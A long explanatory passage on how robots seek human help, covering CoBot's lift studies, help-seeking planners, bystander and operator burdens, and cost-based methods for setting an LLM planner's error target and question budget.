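The robot spent a quarter of its working time, or one minute per task, waiting for help. On tasks that needed the lift, it waited there for an average of about 56 seconds. Veloso and colleagues conclude that people are willing to help a robot that also does jobs for them. Even people who had never booked the robot helped it in and out of the lift.

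These figures measure only the robot's time. The record doesn't include the time helpers lost, which for someone who rode up with CoBot may have been a few seconds or half a minute. It also doesn't count refusals. A rider who ignored the robot appears only as a longer wait, because the robot stayed where it was until somebody helped. After five minutes without help, it emailed the research group, but this was seldom necessary.

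The completion figure is also less certain than it looks. If nobody pressed the "Done" button at the end of a task, CoBot marked the task as complete and moved on, so some of the 140 may have ended with nobody there. The help rate depends on what counts as help. Passers-by had to help with 66 of the 140 tasks, a trial-wise rate of 47%. But the robot also asked someone to press a button at the end of every task, and counting those requests would raise the rate to 100%.

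Wrong answers did less damage here than they would in the kitchen. If a rider wrongly told CoBot that it had reached its floor, the robot worked out where it was as soon as it rolled out and asked for another ride, losing some time but breaking nothing. A robot can tolerate less accurate helpers if it can check their answers before doing anything irreversible. Veloso and colleagues also trained CoBot to read the floor number inside the lift with its camera and ask a person only if that failed, which would remove one of the five small jobs.

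### When nobody is at the lift

A mobile robot that needs help at a lift can wait for a passer-by, or it can go to an office and ask someone to walk back with it. The second option interrupts a person who had no reason to be at the lift. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, built a planner for this choice. They first surveyed 50 people about imagined requests from a robot in an office building.

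Respondents' willingness to help depended on whether they were in a meeting, how recently the robot had last asked them and how often it had asked that week. Most would walk up to 15 metres, and 17% would come from anywhere in the building. They were less willing to help again soon if their trip had been unnecessary. If they had found nobody else at the lift, 69% would help again within eight hours, compared with 47% if another possible helper had turned up there. Even in the second case, 83% were willing to help again at some point.

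The effect of frequency agrees with what Nanavati and colleagues later saw in their virtual office. But the respondents came from a university website for study volunteers, and they were predicting their own behaviour in a 45-minute survey. People may be less willing to help than they predicted when a robot actually comes to their door for the third time in a week.

The planner works out an expected cost for each office and goes to the cheapest:

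$$K = T + p\Big[A + w\big(H + p_L U + (1-e)(D+F)\big) + (1-w)F\Big] + (1-p)F.$$

$T$ is the cost of the robot's trip to the office, and $p$ is the chance that the person is there. $A$ is the cost of interrupting them, and $w$ is the chance that they agree; both depend on how busy they are and on how recently and often the robot has asked. $H$ is the cost of their walk to the lift. $U$ is the cost of fetching them for nothing, which happens if someone else is already at the lift, with probability $p_L$. The person completes the job with probability $e$, and a failed attempt costs $D$. $F$ is the cost of having to try another office. Computing $F$ exactly would require planning every later visit, which takes too long for a whole building, so the robot uses a fixed penalty larger than the cost of any successful request.

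Suppose $F = 300$ and both people are in, know how to use a lift and would find nobody else there. The person in the nearer office has helped twice this week, so $T = 20$, $A = 30$, $w = 0.5$ and $H = 20$, and the cost is $20 + 30 + 0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 300 = 210$. The person further away has not helped for a month, so $T = 60$, $A = 10$, $w = 0.8$ and $H = 60$, and the cost is $60 + 10 + 0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 300 = 178$. The robot drives past the nearer office to ask the person further away, because that cost is lower.

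This spreads requests more evenly than always asking the nearest person, but only if the penalty for repeated asking is about right. The survey shows that frequency matters but not how large the penalty should be, and Rosenthal and Veloso chose each person's willingness to help at random in their simulations.

The robot must also decide how long to wait at the lift before it tries the offices. Rosenthal and Veloso use a rule from the "ski rental" problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last rents until the total rent equals the price of buying skis, then buys them. If fetching someone from an office takes about three minutes, the robot waits three minutes and then goes. This way, it never takes more than about twice as long as if it had gone at once.

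In a simulated corridor with 28 offices, a robot that only waited at the lift took an average of five minutes to find help on a busier floor and ten on a quieter one. A robot that went straight to the offices nearly always found help within three minutes, but interrupted an office worker every time. Waiting first and then searching took longer than going straight to the offices but less time than only waiting, and cut the number of offices visited by half on the busier floor and by 20% on the quieter one.

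That is roughly what a three-minute wait should achieve. If riders arrive at random, one comes within three minutes 45% of the time on the busier floor and 26% on the quieter one. The benefit depends on how often people pass by, so in a flat where one other person lives, waiting in the kitchen for a volunteer would save very few interruptions.

Rosenthal and Veloso then tried both approaches on the real robot. At first CoBot only waited at the lift, and over 66 multi-floor tasks it got help after an average of one minute. Both figures match those Veloso and colleagues give for a two-week period, so they probably come from the same runs. The wait was much shorter than the lift traffic would suggest because curious people were following the robot around, so it often had a helper with it.

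By the time the team tested the full planner, the novelty had worn off, and CoBot's average wait at the lift before it set off for the offices had more than tripled to 190 seconds. The wait would probably have been longer if the robot had stayed until a rider came, as it did in the first phase. A designer who relied on waiting times from the first fortnight would have badly underestimated the later ones.

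The crowd had gone, so there were fewer people to ask. The robot's rule had also changed, and nobody ran the old rule alongside the new one for comparison. The record therefore doesn't show that people lost patience with the robot. Rosenthal and Veloso call the second phase preliminary. They also compare the 190 seconds with the five to ten minutes expected from waiting alone, but the 190 seconds leaves out the time spent finding someone in an office, so the comparison favors the planner.

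### Strangers in public places

CoBot's helpers worked in the building, could book the robot themselves and were usually about to press the lift button anyway. A robot that approaches strangers has none of these advantages. Liang, Ricci and colleagues, in *I Can’t Help Myself! "Asking for Help" through an Elicitation Study*, presented in 2025, drove a robot consisting of a screen on wheels around two university buildings and had it ask people for directions to places up to 20 metres away. (This Liang is not the one who developed introspective planning.)

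A hidden operator controlled the robot throughout. In half of the sessions the screen showed the operator's face. In the others it showed a moving sound wave, and software made the voice sound robotic, so the robot seemed to act on its own.

| | Operator's face shown | Seemingly autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 51 | 151 |
| Times the robot got directions | 34 (67%) | 34 (23%) |
| People asked per set of directions | 1.5 | 4.4 |
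| Sets of directions that came with extra help, such as opening a door | 26% | 3% |

The percentages are approximate because some of the 34 conversations involved groups, and the researchers left out 18 people who gave directions but knew the operator or the project. Even if all 18 had met the seemingly autonomous robot one by one, its rate would rise only to 34%, so the gap between the two versions is probably real. The cause of the gap is less certain, because the seemingly autonomous robot had a black screen whenever it wasn't talking, and some people may have thought it odd or broken. Earlier research had found that people helped a robot faster when they thought it was autonomous, so a human face may not always bring more help.

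The 23% rate is close to the 29% that the mail robot got in Nanavati and colleagues' online game, although the people the seemingly autonomous robot stopped were unpaid and could walk on. It stopped more than four people for each set of directions it received, so a log that recorded only answers would miss most of the interruptions.

Refusals also varied. Most people who turned the robot down said "no", "I'm sorry" or "I don't know", and those who said "I don't know" may not have known the answer. Others ignored it, stared or took pictures. In one pair, one person refused and hid from the robot, while the other talked to a passer-by and then started to answer the robot. The angriest response was to the version with a human face. One person looked at the operator on the screen, swore, called it an evil robot and told it to die. A robot that treats every refusal as a missing answer would not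 learn that an insult is a good reason to leave the area and an apology is not.

People who agreed to help did not always give an answer that a robot could use. In 47 of the 68 conversations, their words were ambiguous without the gesture that went with them, such as "yeah, that way" said while pointing. A robot that could only process speech would still have been lost after receiving help in about two-thirds of the successful cases. Liang and colleagues did not check whether the directions were correct, so the share of requests that would have got the robot to its destination could be lower still.

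Delivery robots on pavements depend on strangers for physical help. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2024) gather field reports of people who cleared snow in front of a delivery robot, pushed it or moved an obstacle. (This is not the Yu who tested MICoBot.) A window cleaner stopped work to let some robots pass. In an earlier study of 177 TikTok videos, the team had identified three typical problems: the robot is blocked, is stuck or can't press the button at a crossing.

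These accounts are good evidence that people help, sometimes without being asked. They can't show how often people help, because they leave out those who walked past. The videos are a particularly selective sample, since people post encounters they find funny or touching and rarely film a robot during a long wait at traffic lights.

Yu and colleagues had 24 people meet delivery robots in virtual reality to see what would make people more willing to help. The robots asked for help in words, showed emotion or turned the job into a game by projecting images onto the ground. In one game, pushing a stuck robot forwards made a projected Pac-Man chase ghosts. The games made people more willing to help, particularly with jobs that took more physical effort. People found spoken requests less polite and more uncomfortable. They felt sympathy for the emotional robots but saw them as less competent or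 reliable. The study measured willingness among volunteers in headsets who weren't on their way anywhere, so it can't show how many real pedestrians would stop.

Yu and colleagues draw on earlier research that distinguishes between seeing such help as care and seeing it as invisible labour. The two views are compatible. A pedestrian may enjoy freeing a robot from the snow, while the delivery company saves the wages of someone it would otherwise have to send. A game may make the work more pleasant, but the pedestrian is still unpaid, and chasing ghosts may not be much fun after many rounds on the same corner.

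### Calls to the operator

A robot that can't rely on strangers for help needs people assigned to help it. Members of CoBot's research group did this job, and the record of their work shows how easily a figure on assistance can mislead. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) covers three and a half years in which the four CoBot robots drove 1,006 kilometres over 3,199 deployments. An operator had to correct the robot's estimate of its own position in 196 deployments, while the other 94% needed no such correction.

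That figure leaves out every lift ride, every parcel that someone loaded and every press of the "Done" button, because the researchers were testing how well the robots tracked their own position. On its own, it understates how often CoBots needed help. During the fortnight of errands, nearly half of the tasks required help from a passer-by.

The choice of denominator matters as much. The average deployment covered only 314 metres and lasted 24 minutes, so most had little time to go wrong. Some deployments needed more than one correction, for a total of about 220, or one every 4.5 kilometres. At that rate, a robot on a 45-kilometre round would need about ten. Idle CoBots also drove to random places, which added kilometres but no errands, so the robots look better when help is measured per kilometre than per errand.

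More than 80% of the corrections came within the first half-kilometre of a deployment, which Biswas and Veloso attribute largely to operators entering the wrong starting position. They may be right, but the average deployment was shorter than half a kilometre, so much of the driving took place in that stretch anyway.

Companies that report how often their robotaxis or delivery robots call a remote operator have to make the same choices about what to count. Readers can tell little about the operator's burden from a figure such as "one operator for 20 vehicles". Suppose each vehicle averages 25 kilometres an hour and requests help once every 50 kilometres, so the operator gets ten requests an hour. If each request takes one minute, including the switch from the previous vehicle, the operator is busy for ten minutes of that hour. At five minutes each, the total is 50 minutes, and vehicles will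 often have to wait while the operator helps another. To calculate a fan-out, a reader needs the number of requests, the time each one takes and the distance or hours they cover, all from the same period.

The reader also needs to know which events a record counts as requests. The corrections in the CoBot record are operator interventions, whether or not the robot had noticed a problem. A company could report only the calls its vehicles start and leave out the times when staff step in unprompted or drive out to collect a stranded vehicle. Robots that fail without asking for help would then look more independent than robots that ask in time. The company running the robots usually keeps these records and decides which totals to publish, so the missing categories deserve as much attention as the published ones.

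### Owners, bystanders and paid operators

CoBot got help from three groups: the people who sent it on errands, people who happened to be at the lift, and the staff responsible for it. These groups differ in what they gain from helping and how freely they can refuse.

| Helper | Who gains from the help | Who bears the burden | Can the helper refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, or whoever gave the robot the task | The helper | The helper | Yes, but their own task may go undone |
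| Bystander | The robot's owner or customer | The helper, unpaid | Yes, usually at no cost |
| Paid operator | The employer and its customers | The employer pays for the time; the operator gets tired | Rarely |

Asking an owner for help is easiest to justify, because the person who loses the time also gets the result. CoBot's users accordingly responded quickly at the start and end of their tasks. But owners can also decide that the robot isn't worth the trouble, so designers should track whether owners keep using it as well as how often they answer.

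Bystanders can walk away, which protects them and makes their refusals informative. If 77% of people decline to give directions, the robot is asking for more than most want to give. But bystanders can't switch the robot off or change its settings, and a robot that gets one answer from every four or five people has an incentive to keep stopping them. To limit this, a cap on requests has to count everyone the robot approaches, not only those who answer.

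Paid operators have the least freedom to refuse calls, so a near-perfect response rate from them is little evidence of how heavy the burden is. An overloaded operator is more likely to answer late or to approve the robot's proposals without looking, as Anthropic's testers did. Response times and answer accuracy at the busiest hour would be a better measure of the burden than the share of calls answered.

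Not everyone fits into one of these groups. When CoBot delivered a spoken message, it interrupted the recipient to ask whether they were ready to hear it, although the sender had booked the robot. People are in a similar position when someone else in their household buys a robot that puts its questions to whoever is in the room.

A designer can also move the burden from one group to another without reducing it. Someone who sent CoBot upstairs with a document saved themselves the trip and had to give the robot almost no help, because people in the lift pressed the buttons for it. If a home robot sends its hardest questions to a remote operator, the owner gets fewer requests for help, but the operator's workload rises by at least as much, because someone who has never seen the kitchen takes longer to tell the bowls apart.

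## Choosing the target error level

A designer has to decide how many questions the robot should ask. In planners like KnowNo, that means setting the target error level, ε. Researchers have mostly tested round figures such as 0.15 or 0.05, which are fine for comparing planners but aren't based on what a household or delivery company needs. A designer can choose better by estimating how bad a failure would be, how burdensome a question is, and how many failures the extra questions prevent.

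### When one question is worth asking

Let $L$ be the cost of a failure, $c$ the interruption cost of one question and $p$ the probability that the robot's preferred action is wrong. (This $L$ is not the switching time in the burden formula.) Acting alone has an expected cost of $pL$, and asking someone who always answers correctly costs $c$. The robot should therefore ask when

$$pL > c.$$

It is convenient to measure both interruptions and errors in minutes of the person's time. If a question takes one minute, including the time to switch tasks, and a wrong action takes 20 minutes to fix, the robot should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1/20, or 5%.

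The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a difficult case instead of guessing. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives a cost-based version close to the one above, in which the system abstains when its expected loss on a case exceeds the cost of abstaining.

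*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied similar reasoning to software that shares work with a person. Its example, LookOut, read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then chose the option with the highest expected value, which was to open the calendar when the probability was high, ask the user when it was intermediate, and do nothing when it was low.

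A robot can also leave a task undone, and it should when the loss from doing so is smaller than the burden of a question. For example, a robot that isn't sure whether someone wants the cushions straightened can leave them as they are. A question is worthwhile only if $c$ is smaller than both $pL$ and the loss from leaving the task undone.

The thresholds also depend on what the person is doing. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, and failing to act does more harm when the user is in a hurry. If the person is on a phone call, a question might take three minutes of their time instead of one, and the robot's threshold would rise from 5% to 15%.

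People also give wrong answers. If the answer accuracy is $a$, and a wrong answer does as much damage as a wrong guess, asking costs $c + (1-a)L$. The robot should then ask when

$$(a + p - 1)L > c.$$

If the person answers correctly 95% of the time, the threshold in the example doubles from 5% to 10%. When the robot is 97% sure, asking makes things worse even if the question doesn't burden the person, because the person is more likely to be wrong than the robot.

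That formula assumes the person's mistakes are unrelated to the robot's, which suits someone who misreads the options. A person who complacently approves a proposal without reading it, however, is wrong only when the robot is wrong. If the person approves a share $r$ of proposals unread and answers the rest correctly, then $a = 1 - rp$ and the rule becomes $p(1-r)L > c$. Approving half the proposals unread also doubles the threshold, to 10%, and if the person reads none of them, asking is never worthwhile.

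### From one question to a whole system

A designer usually sets one ε for thousands of tasks. If $h(\varepsilon)$ is the average number of questions per task, and the robot fails at exactly the rate the designer permits, the expected cost of a task is

$$L\varepsilon + c\,h(\varepsilon).$$

Lowering ε reduces the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where a small change in ε makes no difference to it, which gives

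$$-h'(\varepsilon) = \frac{L}{c}.$$

Lowering the target error level ε prevents some failures but makes the robot ask more questions. To choose ε, the designer should decide how many questions would be as bad as one failure. If that number is 20, the designer should keep lowering ε as long as avoiding one more failure takes fewer than 20 extra questions.

Suppose a robot faces 100 tasks of three kinds, and a perfect helper is available.

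| Tasks | Chance that the robot is wrong | Failures avoided by asking about all of them | Questions per failure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 very doubtful | 50% | 10 | 2 |
| 30 somewhat doubtful | 20% | 6 | 5 |
| 50 nearly certain | 2% | 1 | 50 |

If preventing one failure is worth 20 questions, the robot should ask about the first 50 tasks and act alone on the rest. It will then fail about once in 100 tasks, so the best ε is 0.01. Asking about the last 50 tasks as well would prevent only one more failure, even though asking about all 100 averages 5.9 questions per failure avoided.

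The system rule and the rule for a single question agree because avoiding one failure takes $1/p$ questions, and $1/p = L/c$ is equivalent to $p = c/L$. This requires $p$ to be accurate, but a language model's scores often aren't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probability estimates contain errors. Conformal prediction corrects the overall failure rate, but it can't ensure that questions go to the tasks that most need them.

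A designer should therefore test the robot at several values of ε and count the interruptions and actual failures at each, rather than using ε as the failure rate, since planners often fail less than their target allows. A wrong action should count for more than a task the person halted, because halting rarely breaks anything. Comparing the total burden of failures and interruptions across all the settings is safer than looking for a single point where the condition holds, because a real curve may be irregular and have several such points.

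### Questions per extra success

In the office kitchen, KnowNo completed 76% of tasks, against 51% for a robot that never asked. It asked in 67% of tasks, so each extra success took 67/25, or about 2.7, questions. If a failed task wastes more than three minutes of a person's time and a question takes one, asking seems worthwhile.

KnowNo produced about as many correct plans as the robot would have by asking for help on 67 out of 100 tasks picked at random. Without help, 62% of the robot's plans were correct. If it had asked the person what to do on those 67 tasks, all 67 plans would have been right, along with 62% of the other 33, for a total of about 87.

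This doesn't necessarily mean that KnowNo asked about the wrong tasks, because a halt, which happens when the right action is missing from the set, also counts as a failure. The published totals are compatible with a robot that was right every time it acted alone and whose 13 failed plans were all halts. Letting the person name the missing action would then fix all 13. The totals are also compatible with a robot that chose its questions no better than chance, in which case the failures all came from actions it took alone and letting the person name a missing action would gain nothing.

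The kitchen figure is also an average, measured from a robot that never asks for help. To see how many more help requests the last few points of success require, we need a planner tested at two settings. Wang and colleagues ran S-ATLAS, their planner for robot teams, on 110 simulated missions with success targets of 90% and 95%. They report the help rate as a share of individual robots' decisions, but the paper's team sizes and time limits work out to about 29 decisions per mission.

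| | No help | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions planned correctly | 88% | 94.6% | 96.6% |
| Questions per 100 missions | 0 | 128 | 233 |
| Questions per extra success, compared with no help | – | 19 | 27 |
| Questions per extra success, compared with the previous column | – | 19 | 53 |

An owner who thinks a failed mission is worth 40 questions might look at the average of 27 and choose the 95% target. But moving from 90% to 95% took 53 questions per extra success, so that owner should stay at 90%. (The question counts are rough, since they include decisions by robots that had already finished. Leaving those out would bring the 53 down to about 46, which doesn't change the choice.)

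The number of questions per added success can't rank S-ATLAS against KnowNo. A KnowNo kitchen task has one decision, and the robot gets 38% of these decisions wrong, so even a random question has a good chance of helping. S-ATLAS without help fails in 12 of 100 missions, which contain nearly 2,900 decisions. If each failure comes from one bad decision, a robot asking at random would need about 240 questions to find one. S-ATLAS needs 19, so it picks its questions far better than chance, even though it asks more of them per added success than KnowNo does.

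### A budget implies a price

The grid-world planner introduced at the start provides four settings. If questions were independent, its step-wise and mission-wise help rates would fit missions of about seven steps. On that basis, we get these rough estimates of the trade-off between task success and interruptions.

| Change in ε | Extra questions per 100 missions | Failures avoided per 100 missions | Questions per failure avoided |
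|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.10 | 25 | 1.2 | 20 |
| 0.10 to 0.05 | 39 | 1.4 | 28 |
| 0.05 to 0.04 | 12 | 0.1 | about 120 |

The last figure depends on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, so it could easily be half as large or several times larger.

An owner who considers one failure as bad as 25 questions should choose ε = 0.10, and the robot will then ask about 50 questions per 100 missions. An owner who instead just allows 50 questions per 100 missions gets the same robot, and has in effect judged a failure to be as bad as 20 to 28 questions. Setting an error target also implies such a judgment, since ε = 0.05 makes sense only for someone who considers a failure as bad as 28 to about 120 questions.

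Research on classifiers covers all three ways of choosing the error level. Besides Chow's cost-based model, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes one that handles as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among them below a target, and one that sets a minimum for coverage, the share of cases the classifier handles itself. *MOBA* (2019) notes that a cap on abstentions is appealing because the designer has to know the cost of errors but doesn't have to state a cost for abstaining. A question budget is attractive for the same reason, since most people can name a daily limit, such as ten questions, even though few could say how many questions they would answer to prevent a broken bowl.

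A fixed penalty per question and a fixed budget of questions are equivalent only while the tasks stay the same. Suppose guests arrive and the robot is unsure twice as often for a week. With a fixed penalty it will ask more questions, and with a fixed budget it will make more mistakes. The penalty is better if the owner could spare more time that week but would rather not, while the budget is better for a remote operator who has no more time, however serious a failure would be.

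If someone has chosen a limit on questions by feel, a useful check is to work out how many questions the limit implies it is worth asking to prevent one error. If a family's limit of five questions a day implies that preventing a spoiled dinner is worth only two questions, they will probably want to raise the limit.

### How much the uncertainty about c matters

The main weakness here is the choice of $c$. Nanavati and colleagues set their mail robot's penalty at 0.2 per request because it produced a useful number of questions, not because they had measured how much people mind being asked.

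If only the present encounter is considered, doubling that penalty would raise the chance of help needed to justify a request from about 21% to about 41%. The robot should then pass an average person at medium busyness without asking, even if it has asked them at only one encounter in five, but should still ask an average person with free time.

The choice of planner is less sensitive to the penalty for each request. If we keep participants' recorded behaviour and raise the penalty to 0.4, the full planner's average reward falls from 2.74 to 1.19 but is still the highest. The two simpler planners' averages fall just below zero. A robot that guessed rooms and never asked would have received about 0.65, so at the higher penalty the simpler planners' questions lowered their reward.

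The grid-world figures allow a similar test for ε. The next table adds up questions and failures per 100 missions, counting each failure as the number of questions in the first column. That number halves with each row down, which doubles $c$.

| Questions a failure is worth (L/c) | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.04 | Best ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 806 | 590 | 349 | 341 | 0.04 |
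| 100 | 416 | 320 | 219 | 221 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 221 | 185 | 154 | 161 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 123 | 118 | 121 | 131 | 0.10 |
| 12.5 | 75 | 84 | 105 | 116 | 0.15 |

Doubling $c$ sometimes leaves the best ε unchanged and sometimes doubles it. But fixing ε at 0.05 keeps the cost within about 3% of the lowest in the first four rows, even though $c$ is eight times as high in the fourth row as in the first. In the last row, the cost at 0.05 is 40% higher than at the best setting.

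A rough estimate of $c$ is usually enough to choose ε. Near the best setting, the questions saved by a slightly higher ε roughly balance the failures it adds, so a small error in ε makes little difference. The designer needs to know whether a failure is as bad as 10 questions or 100, but usually not whether it is as bad as 40 or 60.

Measured workload supports the same conclusion. Banerjee and colleagues simulated meals using the workload model for people with mobility limitations and gave each method a combined score for success and workload. The robot that never asked for help scored nearly the same as the one that always asked (0.354 and 0.359), so the designer might as well let the person being fed choose.

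### Failures of different gravity

A single ε counts every failure equally. A robot with ε = 0.02 may fail in 20 of 1,000 tasks, and the guarantee doesn't restrict which 20. If 50 of the tasks involve heat, blades or chemicals, all 20 failures could be among them, and the robot would fail at 40% of its dangerous tasks while still meeting its target.

As a remedy, the designer can sort tasks into hazard groups and give each group its own ε, just as the single-question rule sets a lower threshold $c/L$ when $L$ is higher. The robot must be able to identify the group from what it knows before it asks, such as the instruction and the objects in view. For example, "anything that goes in the microwave" works as a group, but "tasks where the right answer turns out to be the plastic bowl" doesn't, because the robot would need to know the answer before asking.

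In *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, separate thresholds for different classes gave a better tradeoff between errors and rejections than Chow's single threshold when the classifier's probabilities were inaccurate. A language model may well be overconfident about some kinds of task and not others, so separate error targets for each kind could help even where the failures are equally serious.

Hazard groups are hard to calibrate because each one needs its own data, and dangerous situations are the hardest to collect. Wang and colleagues note that the threshold's position among the $N$ calibration scores, $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, can't exceed $N$. A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 scenarios from each group, and a 0.1% target needs 999. With fewer, the robot can't rule out any option and has to ask every time. Ren and colleagues use a correction to make the guarantee hold for 99%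 of calibration sets. This raises the minimum for a 1% target to about 460 scenarios, more than the 400 they labelled for each setting.

For the rarest and worst hazards, having the robot ask every time may be the right policy. The designer then doesn't need to estimate $p$, but does need a reliable way to recognise these hazards.

The person's answer also has to be accurate enough. If the robot is wrong about a hazard 1% of the time and the person 5% of the time, replacing the robot's choice with the person's makes failure five times as likely. It is better for the robot to go ahead only if the person's answer matches its own first choice, and otherwise to ask again or stop. If their errors are independent, they will agree on a wrong answer in at most one case in 2,000. This works only if the person answers before seeing the robot's choice, because someone who approves that choice without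 checking it adds no protection.

### Questions that get more annoying

So far, we have treated every question as equally burdensome. If the tenth question of the day annoys people more than the first, the obvious response is to start with a low threshold and raise it as the day goes on.

Raising the threshold with each question is a mistake if a question's burden depends only on how many came before it. Suppose the first question has a burden of one minute and each later one has half a minute more than the last, so the tenth has a burden of 5.5 minutes. With $L$ at 20 minutes, a robot that considers only the next question would ask the first at any doubt above 5% and the tenth only above 28%. Its morning questions about small doubts would make the afternoon's questions more burdensome. An extra early question moves every later one up a place, so it adds as much to the day's total burden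 as the last question does. A robot that expects to ask about ten questions in a day should therefore use a threshold of roughly 28% from the start.

If irritation fades within an hour or two, the spacing of questions matters more than the number per day, and the robot can assume that a question after a long silence adds little burden. The evidence doesn't establish whether irritation fades this quickly. People in the virtual office became less willing to help a robot that asked often, but mainly when they were busy. In the feeding study, accounting for earlier questions did little to improve predictions of workload.

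### Answers that save later questions

A question that isn't worth asking for one task can be worth asking if the answer also applies to later ones. Suppose the robot is 97% sure which mug someone wants, and a mistake wastes 20 minutes. The expected loss is 0.6 minutes, less than the minute the question takes. But if the answer settles the choice for the next 30 mornings, it avoids an expected loss of 18 minutes. When an answer applies to $k$ similar decisions, the threshold falls from $c/L$ to about $c/(kL)$.

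Designers should be wary of this argument because it can justify almost any question. It holds only if the robot stores the answer, recognises the next case where it applies and does not ask again. Preferences also change, so $k$ should reflect how long an answer usually stays valid. A simple check is whether the help rate on familiar tasks falls after the first few weeks.

Some learning needs no questions. LookOut kept tracking which emails led its user to open the calendar and used them as new training examples. A robot could likewise record that someone replaced the glass it had chosen with a mug.

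Learning also makes the calibration out of date, because the old scores were computed before the robot changed. This is easy to forget when the robot improves a little every night. The designer should recalibrate after any substantial change before adjusting ε.

### Long tasks

The same ε can produce very different burdens on different missions. If the S-ATLAS help rates applied equally to every team, a one-robot mission with 15 decisions would involve 0.7 questions on average at the 90% target, and a 15-robot mission with 60 decisions would involve 2.7. The 95% target would raise these to 1.2 and 4.9. A designer who sets ε from short tasks may therefore underestimate how many questions robots will ask during long ones.

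Counting $h$ per task, as the formula does, and choosing ε separately for short and long jobs solves part of the problem. But it is often easier to make mistakes quicker to fix. If a wrong step ruins a ten-step job that takes 20 minutes to redo, the robot should ask when its doubt exceeds 5%. If it can detect the mistake and repeat only that step, which takes two minutes, the threshold rises to 50% and it can skip most of the questions.

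Grouping questions also helps. If a person needs 45 seconds to switch tasks and 15 seconds to answer each question, ten separate questions take ten minutes, while ten asked together take just over three. This only works for questions the robot can foresee, such as which plates to use, and not for problems that arise during the task, such as a plate slipping from its grip.

### Pricing safety against annoyance

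Choosing any ε arguably involves weighing burns against minutes of irritation, although some people will reject this approach because they think the two shouldn't be compared. Horvitz observes that setting a threshold directly still implies a view about the value of each outcome. A designer who sets ε at 0.05 but refuses to assign a value to a burn has still accepted some burns in return for fewer questions. Setting ε as low as possible doesn't avoid the problem, since people who are asked about everything may stop reading the questions.

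Even so, the objection is right that the person who gets burned may not be the person who gets interrupted. An owner is entitled to risk their own soup to avoid interruptions, but has much less right to risk a guest's hand. Adding all the harms into a single total hides this difference, because it lets one person's convenience offset another's injury.

The arithmetic is also unreliable at the extremes. If $L$ is 20,000 minutes, the robot should ask whenever its chance of error is above one in 20,000. No planner described here has been shown to distinguish a chance of one in 20,000 from one in 1,000, so the threshold would be more precise than the error estimates compared against it.

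For serious harm, the designer should set the maximum failure rate first and then look for the robot that meets it with the fewest questions. If even the best available robot would need to ask more questions than people can answer carefully, it shouldn't do that job. For other errors, which in most homes are things like putting cups in the wrong cupboard or choosing the wrong brand of cola, the designer can weigh the burden of each question against the errors it prevents. Removing a hazard is often better than having the robot ask about it. If a household keeps its metal bowls away from the microwave, the robot doesn't need to ask about them.

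### A procedure for designers

1. List the ways the robot can fail, who would suffer and how badly. Put tasks that could seriously hurt someone in their own group, with a fixed limit, a rule to ask every time or a ban.
2. For ordinary failures, estimate $L/c$. Only the ratio matters, so the simplest way is to ask several future users how many questions they would answer to avoid one such failure. Compare this with the minutes each actually takes, including switching. If the two estimates differ by a factor of three, use the whole range.
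3. Run the robot at four or five values of ε on the kinds of task it will meet. Real people should answer, while doing something else. Record questions per task and actual failures.
4. Calculate the extra questions per failure avoided between neighbouring settings. Starting from the most lenient, keep lowering ε while this number is below $L/c$. Check the total cost at each setting in case the curve is irregular.
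5. Repeat step 4 with $c$ halved and doubled. If the answer changes, compare what each setting would cost if the guess were wrong, and pick the one with the smallest worst case.
6. Multiply the questions per task by the tasks per day. If the people who will answer don't have that much time, improve the robot or give it fewer tasks.
7. Calibrate each hazard group separately, with enough scenarios for its target.
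8. Log what happens after deployment, and review ε at fixed intervals and after every major update.

The log needs more than a count of questions.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Scores, hazard group and whether the robot asked, for every decision | Working out how many questions another ε would have produced |
| The robot's first choice and the person's answer | Finding questions that changed nothing |
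| Refusals, ignored questions, answering times, and who was asked | Estimating $c$ and seeing who bears the burden |
| A random sample of actions the robot took alone, checked by a person | Estimating silent errors |
| Halts, corrections, damage and time spent on repairs | Updating $L$ |
| Muted questions, bypassed approvals and days without use | Noticing people who have given up |

The designer can use the second row to test ε directly, by counting how often the answer differed from the robot's first choice among the questions that a slightly higher ε would have removed. If it differed once in 40 questions, and the answers were right, the robot asked 40 questions to avoid one failure. If avoiding a failure is worth only 25 questions, the designer should raise ε.

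The log alone can't show whether ε is too high. When the robot asks a question, the answer shows what would have happened without it, but when the robot acts alone, nobody knows whether a question would have changed anything unless someone checks. A designer who relies only on the questions will therefore keep finding reasons to raise ε and never a reason to lower it. Checking the random sample of actions taken alone corrects this, but the sample has to be fairly large, because even if 100 checked actions contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.
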